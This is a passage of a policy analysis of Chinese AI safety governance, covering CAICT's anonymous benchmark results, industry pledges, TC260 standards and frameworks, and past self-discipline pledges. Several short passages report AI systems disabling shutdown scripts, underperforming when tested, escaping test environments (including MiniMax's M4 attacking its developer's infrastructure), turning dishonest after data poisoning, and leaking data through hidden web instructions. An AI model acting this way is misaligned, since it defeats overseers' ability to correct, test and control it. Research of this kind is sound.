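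Anonymity probably also brings in companies that would otherwise stay away. Britain's AI Safety Institute also withheld the names of the five models in its first results, released in May 2024, and identified them by colour instead, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024).

Buyers can't use such results to choose a model, however. In the coding test, only four of the 15 models were below medium risk, and nine of the 15 were Alibaba's, so a reader can work out that at least five of Alibaba's models were medium or high risk. But DeepSeek's two models could have been the two worst or among the four best.

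CAICT's published results don't always show how large a problem is. It reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model, released in 2025, rose by 200 percent when testers tried to mislead it. The rate therefore tripled, but without a starting figure, readers can't tell whether it rose from 1 percent to 3 or from 20 percent to 60. CAICT disclosed more about a joint test with Ant Group, in which 6 percent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories. Because CAICT gave the model's name and the rate, DeepSeek's customers can at least ask the company about the result.

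Progress is also hard to track. CAICT tested eight models in the first round, 16 at the end of 2024 and 15 in the 2025 coding test, and it changed the questions. If the average improves, the models may have become safer, or CAICT may have tested different ones.

Certificates could give the public an overly favorable picture of test results, because companies can advertise good results and stay silent about bad ones. In March 2024, for example, Baidu's cloud business received a celebratory headline for reaching the "highest level" in a CAICT assessment of knowledge management. The anonymous scores don't reveal which companies did poorly.

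CAICT could publish grades for named models without publishing its full test results. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* uses five grades, from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each hazard. A good grade means that a model is low-risk compared with other available models, not that it is free of risk. Such a grade could help a hospital choose between two models without giving attackers a list of prompts that work.

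### CAICT as secretariat, pledge-keeper and tester

Neither ChinAI nor *Chinese AISI Counterparts* identifies who pays for the tests or gives a fee. The funding source matters because a tester has a reason to please whoever funds it, whether that is its customers or a ministry. Wei Kai argued in 2024 that third-party testers provide a public good and can lower the industry's safety costs. His argument could justify public funding, but it doesn't show that the benchmark receives any. By contrast, Concordia AI disclosed that DeepSeek had paid for its assessment of V4 Pro, and on what terms.

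Even a free test would leave CAICT with a conflict of interest, because it runs the AIIA's secretariat and needs companies to join and stay. It also drafted the pledge and collects the companies' accounts of how they keep it. In its January 2026 report, CAICT says that 18 companies had disclosed their practices in July 2025, so the 43 published summaries came from 18 companies. The same report suggests using tests to check that such disclosures are true, and the announcement on Secrss promises "test verification" of the pledge. If a test showed that a signatory had broken the pledge, CAICT would have to choose between protecting the public and protecting the reputations of the member and the pledge.

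CAICT also does research with companies whose models it tests. Two of its researchers worked with an Alibaba team on *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge about safety. More than 30 organisations helped launch the AI Safety Benchmark. CAICT needs their expertise, but a company that helps to write the questions could train its model on them. Using a secret set of questions would reduce that risk, as would having another laboratory repeat some of the tests.

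The coding results are the best evidence that CAICT isn't only trying to please its members, because it rated 11 of 15 models a medium or high risk and published the figures. But it didn't tell the public which company had the worst model, so the results don't show how it would handle a conflict with a member.

### Testing outside the alliance

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further on frontier risks, developing a risk management framework with Concordia AI and evaluating 18 models. The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers five areas, including cyberattacks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, and AI research that escapes human control. It found that recent reasoning models were much better at persuasion than earlier ones. In the deception tests, contaminating 1 to 5 percent of the data was enough to make models dishonest in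 other areas too.

Companies that signed the Commitments promised to watch for poisoned training data, so the last result is directly relevant to their pledge. CAICT's 2024 data security questions wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they were about leaks of private and company information.

The laboratory also helped develop PACEbench, which tests whether a model can break into realistic networks. In trials that Concordia AI described in 2025, seven leading models completed some simple tasks that involved a single flaw but did much worse in networks of several machines. None got past real defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. This conclusion was soon outdated, because by autumn 2026 MiniMax's M4 had escaped its test environment and attacked the company's own infrastructure. The laboratory's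 2026 update adds 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench.

PACEbench measures a model's capabilities, while many of CAICT's questions test which requests it refuses. A regulator needs both kinds of test, especially for open-weight models, because users can undo these models' refusal training.

Concordia AI also launched a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. People's Daily and a Xinhua newspaper covered it, so state media were willing to publicise safety testing by an organisation outside the ministries. The platform is not entirely separate from the alliance, because Concordia AI holds a post on the AIIA's safety committee.

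Foreign tests that name the models show how much the Chinese developers differ. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives results from a Stanford safety benchmark on which the best possible score is 1. Three of the eight models it covers are Chinese:

| Model | Average | System and operational risks | Content safety | Societal risks | Legal and rights-related risks |
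|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Qwen3 scored higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.74), while R1 was closer to xAI's Grok 4 (0.40), the lowest of the eight models. An anonymous summary might have given only the average for Qwen3, R1 and GLM-4.5-Air, about 0.61, which would have hidden this difference. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because R1 was an older model and GLM-4.5-Air was a smaller version of Zhipu AI's flagship, but readers can allow for that only because they know which models were tested.

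The University of Hong Kong's business school scored 37 named models on how well they avoid hallucination. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro got 73 out of 100, DeepSeek-V3 got 65, DeepSeek-R1 got 60 and MiniMax-01 got 55. R1 was slightly better than V3 on facts (52 against 49) but much worse at staying faithful to the information it was given (68 against 80). A company choosing a model to summarise contracts would want to know about that difference, but couldn't learn it from CAICT's finding that every model hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time.

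Evaluators can also publish named results soon after a model's release. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on 8 July. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that its performance on safeguards and security was "mixed". Chinese readers may distrust an evaluation by a rival government. CAICT would be well placed to publish a second one, but it would have to name the model.

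In July 2026, MIIT's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre began building a benchmark that will assess content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and cover 31 specific risks, according to Richard Chen's report in the South China Morning Post (2026). The centre plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, in which software feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs. None of the six dimensions is named after a frontier risk. The new benchmark would be most useful if the centre published results for each named model. If it also keeps them anonymous, companies could take both tests and advertise only the better result.

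## How alliance work feeds standards and law

A company that ignores an alliance's pledge or skips its tests breaks no law. The same requirement becomes binding once it appears in a regulation, or in a technical standard that regulators use to decide whether a product may launch. In principle, an idea can move from an alliance's white paper or pledge into a group standard, then an industry standard, a national standard and finally a legal rule. There is no well-documented case of an AIIA text completing all these steps, and the standard that matters most to chatbot developers started in a state committee.

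### What the law allows an alliance to do

China's Standardization Law, whose current version took effect in January 2018, recognises five kinds of standard: national, industry, local, group and enterprise. Only national standards can be compulsory, according to China Justice Observer's *Standardization Law*, and many of those are voluntary. An alliance's text therefore doesn't become binding just because a ministry adopts it as an industry standard.

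Article 18, on group standards, encourages learned societies, associations, chambers of commerce, federations and industrial technology alliances to bring companies together to write standards that meet market and innovation needs. Members can agree to adopt such a standard, or the organisation can offer it to anyone who wants to use it. The drafting must be open, transparent and fair, and government departments guide and supervise it. Article 7, in AppInChina's translation, more generally encourages companies, social organisations and research institutes to take part in standardisation.

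| Type of text | Issuer | Legal force | What can make it hard to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Alliance or association | None | A ministry's favour, customers' expectations |
| Group standard | Alliance or association | Voluntary | A customer or certifier that asks for it |
| Industry standard | A ministry, such as MIIT | Voluntary | Use in government programmes and procurement |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards body | Voluntary | Use by a regulator, as in the filing |
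| Compulsory national standard (GB) | State Council or a body it authorises | Binding | Penalties |
| Regulation or law | CAC and other agencies, or the legislature | Binding | Penalties |

Group standards appeal mainly because they are faster to write. China Daily's *Industry bodies to set new standards* (2017) reported that most standards from industry bodies took six to ten months to write, against an average of two years for national ones. Those figures are old, but the difference matters even more in AI, where a two-year-old standard may describe products that are no longer sold.

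Article 5 of the rules on recommendation algorithms, the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by DigiChina), encourages industry organisations to strengthen self-discipline and establish standards and norms. They should also "supervise and guide" providers in improving their service standards and obeying the law. The rules on synthetic media have nearly the same clause.

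The 2023 measures on generative AI are weaker on this point. Article 5 supports cooperation between industry organisations, companies, universities and research institutes on innovation, data, applications and risk prevention. It doesn't mention self-discipline or call for anyone to supervise providers. An alliance that wants to oversee chatbot companies can still rely on the synthetic media rules, which also cover text generation. But no clause in the three sets of rules lets an alliance demand documents or punish a company.

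Tang Ning, a standing director of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that industry bodies could collect case studies, pass on news of security incidents, and bring customers and security companies together to write group standards, perhaps followed by industry and national ones. Someone outside the alliance has to decide whether a group standard goes on to become an industry or national one.

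### From draft to filing standard

The best-documented example is the standard behind the CAC's filing procedure, which public generative AI services must complete whether or not their providers have signed a pledge. TC260 released a draft in October 2023, published the finished text as a technical document in February 2024, and reworked it into a national standard that took effect in November 2025.

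The standard's GB/T prefix marks it as recommended. A company could in theory ignore it, but would then have to persuade the CAC in some other way that its service was safe. Few companies are likely to try this while competitors pass the CAC's review by following the standard.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, with political content first:

- Eight risks concern violations of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, violence and pornography.
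- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or occupation.
- Five concern commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property or leaking trade secrets.
- Seven concern harm to other people's rights, including their health, reputation, privacy and personal information.
- Two concern accuracy and reliability in services where mistakes are costly.

A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. The February 2024 version also set pass marks. At least 90 percent of sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it was supposed to answer. The last requirement kept a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark uses two scores to address the same problem.

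The 2024 text also told providers to watch for long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for models that help with malware or biological or chemical weapons. But it included no tests for these risks, so a company could complete the whole question bank without finding out whether its model would help someone grow a pathogen.

China Media Project found that ten of the first 17 signatories of the 2024 Commitments helped to draft the national standards. TC260 published the first finished version ten months before those companies signed the pledge, so if either text influenced the other, the standard probably influenced the pledge.

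The rules on labelling AI-generated content, also developed inside the state system, have moved further from guidance to legal obligation. TC260 published a practice guide on labelling in August 2023. In September 2025, a compulsory national standard took effect together with CAC measures that require the labels. The guide gave companies time to try out labelling before it became compulsory, which is one of the services an alliance might hope to provide.

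Companies can also join this work directly. In January 2026, TC260's secretariat circulated a draft guide to the security of AI applications. The draft lists 22 organisations that helped write it, including state banks, data centres under several ministries and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's sister institute. Six are technology companies: ByteDance's Volcano Engine, Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group. CAICT isn't among the 22, although the list ends with "and others". For a company the size of Huawei, the AIIA is only one way to influence a standard, and it may not be the best.

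### The MIIT committee and WG9

Two state committees are the most likely to turn an alliance's ideas into standards. The closer one is MIIT's AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1, which writes industry standards. CAICT runs the secretariats of both MIIT/TC1 and the AIIA, so an AIIA specification can become a candidate for an industry standard with little involvement from outside CAICT.

The committee's remit includes testing, data sets, hardware and large models, with AI risk listed last. Its work is also part of a larger plan for industrial growth. The official guide to AI industry standards, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry" as its goal and sets a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. Safety proposals therefore compete for attention with standards for chips, data sets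 and factory software.

TC260's AI safety working group, WG9, has a narrower subject. TC260 announced it on 20 March 2026. Before that, TC260 handled most AI safety work in a group that also dealt with quantum computing and other new technologies. *AI Safety in China #26* lists WG9's chair as Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its vice-chairs as Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, Wei Kai of CAICT, Sheng Xiaobao of a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

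No company has a seat in that leadership. CAICT has one of the five seats, and the others belong to institutions with their own ties to the security authorities, the police or the CAC. Wei Kai would probably advocate for an AIIA proposal there, but he would have to convince colleagues who don't answer to MIIT.

At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for work towards international recognition of test results. The priorities that TC260 published four days later are closer to everyday products:

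- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security practices are
- the security of services that imitate people, such as AI companions
- the safety of agents
- guardrails, the filters and controls around a model
- data security and personal information.

None of the six is specifically about weapons or loss of control, though agent safety could include loss of control. The system of AI safety standards that WG9 is mandated to propose will be a better indication. TC260 published the first version of such a plan in January 2025 to carry out its 2024 governance framework. Concordia AI noted at the time that standards plans had begun to include frontier risks. By spring 2026, TC260 hadn't updated the plan to match its second framework, and it has since published a third framework.

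Concordia AI has a stake in this group as well, because it joined WG9 that spring. Membership gives it good access but also a reason to think the group matters.

### Three governance frameworks in three years

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework surveys risks and recommends measures for developers, companies that use AI, and regulators. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, during the national cybersecurity week.

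The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework classified risks and listed technical and organisational responses. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares that version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, has more than 30 measures for the stages of an AI system's life, including a way to restore an earlier version of the system during development, checks on third-party tools before deployment, and logs once the system is running. It also added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

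The first version of the framework discussed social disruption and AI beyond human control among the risks of applications. The second gave such "derivative" risks, meaning the wider effects of AI on society, a separate heading. Accounts differ on when this category was added. Geopolitechs lists it as a third category in the first version, while Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, writes in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the second version added it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in version 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control.

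Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 again worked under the CAC's guidance, and the first-named drafters were the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). CNCERT had led the work on version 2.0.

The main addition in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is its material on agents. A separate annex covers how to manage their risks, and the main text divides these into misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, unsafe use of tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. It covers AI-controlled robots separately, including the danger that one failure will spread through a whole fleet. A new section on how AI changes cybersecurity includes agents that start attacks on their own to complete a legitimate task.

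The drafters are unusually direct about loss of control. They cite reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they detected that they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to get a better score. In the preface, they also warn about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable, and ask whether the technology could outpace people's ability to predict and control it.

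On loss of control, at least, the state committee TC260 was ahead of the AIIA's general pledge. CAICT and its partners removed the reference to "uncontrollable elements" from the Commitments in July 2025, less than two months before TC260 gave loss of control more space in version 2.0. The industry returned to the subject in the Wuzhen convention of November 2026, seven weeks after version 3.0.

The framework is voluntary, but Wen expects it to serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise products. In CNR's report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre called for more work on routine testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of assessment: a company's own tests, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. CAICT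 could provide the third-party verification through its existing tests, but neither official mentioned it.

### OpenClaw and the division of labour

When OpenClaw spread in early 2026, all these bodies faced the same problem at once. The software acts on its user's own computer, so a hidden instruction on a web page could make it leak private data. *AI Safety in China #26* describes how each organisation responded.

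MIIT issued the first warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February, about serious security risks in certain versions of OpenClaw. CNCERT followed in mid-March with warnings about hidden instructions, malicious plug-ins and agents that misunderstand what the user wants. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after OpenClaw's lobster symbol. Posts about the manual drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times.

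More detailed advice followed the warnings. CNCERT wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 released a draft practice guide that covered choosing a cloud service, installation, configuration, use and removal.

The AIIA concentrated on cloud providers, collecting examples of good practice from them and testing the security of their services. This was sensible because a provider that closes an exposed port or limits an agent's default permissions protects all its customers, including those who don't read the manual. The alliance could also reach the large providers easily, since Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Baidu were already members.

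The bodies' roles partly followed from their powers. A state security ministry can frighten the public into paying attention, and a standards committee can write a text that regulators may later cite. Without opening an investigation, the AIIA could get competitors to hand over technical details and let someone test their services. But the bodies' work overlapped. CNCERT, TC260 and the AIIA's safety committee all wrote advice on deploying the same program, and a company that followed one set would probably have followed much of the others.

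The AIIA's contribution is the hardest to assess because Concordia AI's account of the tests doesn't name the providers or include any results. If the AIIA found weak default settings and the providers changed them, its tests may have done more good than all the warnings. Comparing the providers' settings before and after the tests would settle this, and need not reveal any remaining flaws.

The episode also sped up work on standards. TC260 soon published a 90-page report on agents, described in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, starting with a basic security framework for agents. Six of the eight are planned for the next one to two years. Chinese bodies were also drafting an industry standard on the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect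 models to outside tools.

These drafts offer the best chance yet to observe how alliance work gets into a standard. The AIIA had worked on agent standards before OpenClaw became popular, and its agent commitments date from early February. If a distinctive requirement from those commitments appears in the national standard but not in any earlier TC260 text, that will be good evidence that it came from the alliance.

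### Early rule-maker or ministry channel

On one account, the alliance makes rules before the law does. The best example is agents, where the AIIA had its commitments signed about three months before the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued their joint policy in May. Companies could try out the promises, and officials could see which ones caused trouble, before anyone had to enforce them. Geopolitechs describes a similar preference for soft rules at the CAC, which in 2025 was in no hurry to issue new binding rules and kept its influence through TC260's frameworks.

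But Chinese regulators sometimes move quickly. The CAC and four other agencies issued a final regulation on AI companions on 10 April 2026, about four months after the December 2025 draft, according to AI Safety in China. A group standard usually takes longer. The agencies dropped a requirement that a person take over the conversation in emergencies such as suicidal thoughts, and asked for "necessary intervention measures" instead. They also banned virtual partners for minors. Regulators can act without waiting for an alliance to experiment when the subject is narrow and the political concern is strong.

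In the other account, the alliance is a channel through which a ministry's policy reaches companies. The ethics rules of 2026 fit this account well, because the rules came before the technical detail. On 2 April, MIIT and nine other institutions required universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review AI projects before they begin. CAICT, which is MIIT's own academy, and another standards institute then announced supporting standards on risk assessment, committees, review procedures and reviewers' skills. CAICT also considered opening a centre to carry out such reviews for others.

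If CAICT hosted an ethics review centre, it would have another conflict of interest, because it would conduct reviews under standards it had helped to write. The final rules address a smaller problem by barring a centre from carrying out both the first review and the additional expert review of the same high-risk project.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we treat CAICT, rather than the AIIA's member companies, as the main actor. In an earlier study of the origins of Chinese AI regulations, Sheehan found that regulators adopted stopgap measures for particular applications while asking policy analysts and technical organisations close to the government to explore other options. CAICT fits that description. It can try out ideas on companies at alliance meetings and report back to MIIT, and it can use the same meetings to explain MIIT's decisions.

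On balance, the evidence suggests that the AIIA is not a rule-maker in its own right. The filing standard came from TC260, large companies helped to draft it directly, and the general pledge contains little that regulators had not already raised. The strongest exception is agents, where the AIIA seems to have moved early. An internal record of members rejecting or rewriting a CAICT draft would strengthen the case that the alliance makes its own rules, but neither the AIIA nor CAICT has published one.

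### Where AI legislation stands

As of early November 2026, China had no unified national AI law. It had separate regulations on algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and other subjects, and a few AI clauses in broader laws. Legislators added one of these clauses when they revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but it created no new legal requirements for companies. Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, interpreted the clause mainly as a sign of continued political attention to AI.

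The prospects of a comprehensive AI law have changed several times. Official plans at first mentioned a draft AI law, which encouraged scholars to write model texts, but later plans used vaguer wording. Zhang Linghan, lead author of one of those texts, argued that the approach was evolving rather than stalling. According to AI Safety in China, Zhang expected legislators to put AI provisions into laws already under revision, such as rules on assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law. In April 2026, state media published two articles opposing a unified law, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe".

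The government was more definite by 31 July, when the NDRC's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, promised faster progress on an "Artificial Intelligence Law", according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said the government would speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation. Wang also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin's account gives no date for a draft.

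Three days later, the legislature's standing committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, but none on AI. It did ratify the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative. It also removed the minister of industry and information technology, Li Lecheng, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). His former ministry, which oversees CAICT, could therefore have new priorities by the time a draft law is ready.

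Scholars have meanwhile proposed several versions of the law. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers of foundation models to monitor and assess catastrophic risks, including those from loss of control, and would extend these duties to agents. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University published a 13-page "basic law" that would leave most of the detail to later regulations. The earlier proposals ran to about 30 pages. Scholars at Zhejiang University released another proposal in October.

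The choice between a long law and a short one matters to the alliances. A long law could require risk assessments directly, and companies would have to carry them out whatever pledges they had signed. A short law would require many more supporting rules and standards, and MIIT/TC1 and WG9 would probably write a good part of them. CAICT already has people on both committees, so it would have more chances to turn the AIIA's pledges and tests into requirements.

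## Why companies keep or break industry pledges

Although the 2024 Commitments aren't legally binding, the alliance could expel or embarrass a company that breaks them, officials could favour its competitors, and customers could go elsewhere. But safety work takes money and time, and a company that delays a launch can lose users to a rival that doesn't.

### What a company could lose or gain

The Commitments have no procedure for removing a signatory. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes what the companies promised but mentions no penalty, though CAICT may have rebuked companies in private. Expelling DeepSeek or Alibaba would also hurt the alliance, which would lose a famous member and some insight into how leading developers work.

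CAICT knows which companies did badly in its safety tests and could easily embarrass them, but it publishes the scores without names. Outsiders have named companies. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F, which may have helped to prompt the company's risk policy, although regulators' warnings are at least as likely an explanation.

Chinese AI companies have good reason to seek officials' goodwill. Local governments offer office space, some computing power and access to city and provincial leaders, according to Asia Society, and companies often say the access is the most valuable part. But those leaders' superiors assess them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A company can help with all four without testing a model for dangerous capabilities. The AIIA's best-documented reward, the money iDeepWise received after its 2018 competition, was also for a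 product, not for keeping a pledge.

Easier filing would be a stronger incentive, because a company can't launch a public chatbot without filing. But Zhang and colleagues mention no faster filing process for signatories.

A ministry or state bank could also require its suppliers to sign the Commitments or pass a CAICT test, but no account of the pledge cites a public contract with such a condition. There is better evidence of demand from buyers in general, since companies enter CAICT's tests largely because a good score helps them sell. However, these buyers reward the certificate, which a company can earn without keeping its other promises.

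### Price, speed and computing power

Many Chinese developers have little money to spare for safety. Asia Society reported from the 2026 World AI Conference that text chatbots and general assistants earn little in China. The number of models at the exhibition had fallen dramatically from more than 100 a year earlier. A company struggling to survive will find it hard to justify safety tests that its customers can't see.

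Careful testing also takes time. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out about a month apart in summer 2026. The American government evaluated GLM-5.2 and published the results 22 days after the model's release. If tests before launch took that long, a developer could lose most of its lead over the next model.

Several of Asia Society's Chinese contacts argued that American chip restrictions leave developers with fewer resources for testing and make them more likely to cut corners. These contacts want the restrictions lifted, so they have an interest in making this argument. Testing a finished model usually takes far less computing power than training it, but it may need engineers who already have to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips.

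Each company bears these costs alone, but the whole industry benefits if nobody causes a scandal. Every developer therefore has some reason to sign the pledge and leave the expensive parts of it to others.

### The internet pledge of 2002

The Internet Society of China launched a self-discipline pledge on 16 March 2002. The pledge soon had more than 300 signatories, including Yahoo's Chinese-language site, according to Government Technology's *China Internet Portals Sign Pact*. Signatories promised to protect users' information and compete fairly. They also promised not to publish anything that might endanger state security or social stability, to remove such material when users posted it, and to block websites that spread it.

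The Internet Society of China's *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry* (2002) has stricter written terms than the AIIA's Commitments. Any signatory can report another, and the society can investigate. If it confirms a harmful violation, it can inform the other signatories or cancel the company's membership of the pledge. Companies can leave at any time if they notify the society.

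The state was closely involved. In Guangdong, the provincial communications regulator helped organise a ceremony where Tencent (2002) and 20 other companies signed. At about the same time, new regulations required internet companies to censor news, as CPJ's *New regulations require Internet companies to censor news* (2002) reported. In December 2003, Sina, Sohu, NetEase and dozens of other news sites signed another pledge to submit to government administration, according to the CECC, a US government commission on China.

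It is hard to tell how much the 2002 pledge changed what companies did, because they would have had to censor without it. The society's record of complaints, investigations and expulsions would show whether the society itself ever enforced the pledge.

### The platforms' promises of 2021

On 10 April 2021, China's competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms, a practice known as "pick one of two". Three days later the regulator, together with the CAC and the tax agency, summoned 34 internet companies. It gave them a month to correct any illegal conduct and told them to promise publicly to obey the law. Those that continued to break the rules would face "severe punishment", according to Caixin's *China’s Market Regulator Publishes Tech Firms’ Vows of Virtue* (2021).

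The regulator published all 34 promises within three days of the meeting. ByteDance and Kuaishou promised to keep shoddy goods and unsafe food off their video platforms, and Baidu promised to protect personal data better. Caixin's *Meituan, ByteDance Pledge to Comply With China’s Antitrust Laws* (2021) reported that Meituan, the largest food delivery company, promised not to use "unreasonable means" to make merchants "pick one of two". This wording left Meituan some room to make merchants choose by means it considered reasonable.

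The regulator opened a case against Meituan the same month. In October it fined the company 3.44 billion yuan and ordered it to return 1.29 billion yuan in deposits that merchants had paid under exclusive deals. This doesn't prove that Meituan broke its promise, because the conduct began in 2018 and the regulator's annual report, *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）* (国家反垄断局, 2022), doesn't specify whether any of it continued after April.

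The same report concludes that forced exclusivity on the platforms had "basically stopped". This finding calls for some caution because the regulator was judging its own campaign. But the regulator had also checked how the 34 companies were correcting their conduct, and merchants had good reason to complain if the practice continued.

### The carmakers' pledge of 2023

Sixteen carmakers, including BYD, Nio and Tesla, signed a letter with their industry association at a forum in Shanghai on 6 July 2023. They made four promises, on fair competition, honest advertising, quality and social responsibility. In the first, they agreed not to disrupt competition with "abnormal prices", which many people took as a truce in the price war that Tesla had started. Digitimes (2023) reported that MIIT had directed the association to bring the companies together, and Finet (2023) reported that "relevant departments"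 witnessed the signing.

The discounts continued with almost no break. Yicai Global reported new offers from two Volkswagen joint ventures on 6 and 7 July and from Tesla on 7 July. The joint ventures' Chinese parent companies had signed the pledge. Nobody had defined an abnormal price, so the companies could claim that their prices were acceptable.

On 8 July the association withdrew the words about prices because they conflicted with the Anti-Monopoly Law. Zou's *Chinese Automobile Association Takes back its Floor Price Setting Words* (2023) reports that it told the carmakers to set their prices independently. Fortune's *Pledge against ‘abnormal pricing practices’ retracted two days after being announced* (2023) describes this as deleting one of the four commitments. The Chinese text on Finet shows that the words were only the end of the first commitment, so most of the letter remained.

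The price war was still going on in February 2026. *China rushes to stem price war in autos* (Chan, 2026) reports that by then it had cost the industry an estimated 471 billion yuan in output over three years. The state had meanwhile turned to firmer measures. NPC Observer reported that officials proposed changes to the Pricing Law in July 2025, partly to curb price wars. In February 2026, the competition regulator issued guidelines that forbid carmakers from pricing below cost to squeeze out competitors.

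### What competition law allows

Chinese law encourages industry self-discipline but also limits it. Under the State Council's antitrust guidelines for industry associations, issued in January 2024, an association should strengthen self-discipline in its industry, but it may not organise agreements between competitors that restrict competition, such as agreements to fix prices.

Some companies have used the language of self-discipline to run a cartel. In Fengcheng, Jiangxi province, eight concrete makers signed an "industry self-discipline" agreement in 2012 and used it to fix prices, limit output and boycott outsiders. In 2021, the provincial regulator imposed penalties totalling 286 million yuan and recommended that the authorities cancel their association's registration. The courts have since dealt with a similar case involving a cement association, which Huanqiu lists among the model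 antitrust cases of 2025.

Two concrete makers in Fengdu, near Chongqing, monitored each other more closely than any AI pledge provides for. Each sent staff to the other's office to inspect sales contracts every day and check the trucks' satellite tracking. The regulator fined them 23 million yuan. Their "self-discipline" agreement probably worked because it made both companies money, which a pledge to spend more on safety does not do.

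A promise to test models or publish the results is unlikely to cause trouble under these rules. An agreement among AI developers to limit their output or charge a minimum price would be much riskier, as would a joint refusal to do business with a company that had broken the pledge. Competitors therefore can't use some of the harshest penalties against each other, and the carmakers' case suggests that MIIT's support would not protect them if they did. A regulator would have to impose such penalties.

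### Responsible Care

The best-known study of self-regulation without sanctions is about American chemical companies. Their trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices and send the association a yearly assessment of their own progress, signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

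King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members among about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. There were 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They took each factory's toxic emissions from a public register, weighted the chemicals by how poisonous they were, and estimated what a factory of that size and type would normally emit. This let them measure which companies were dirtier than expected and how quickly each one improved.

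Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and King and Lenox found no evidence that they improved faster afterwards. In the simpler models, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme didn't speed up members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed it.

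The result has other limits. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. Members may also have made progress that the register didn't capture, such as in preventing accidents.

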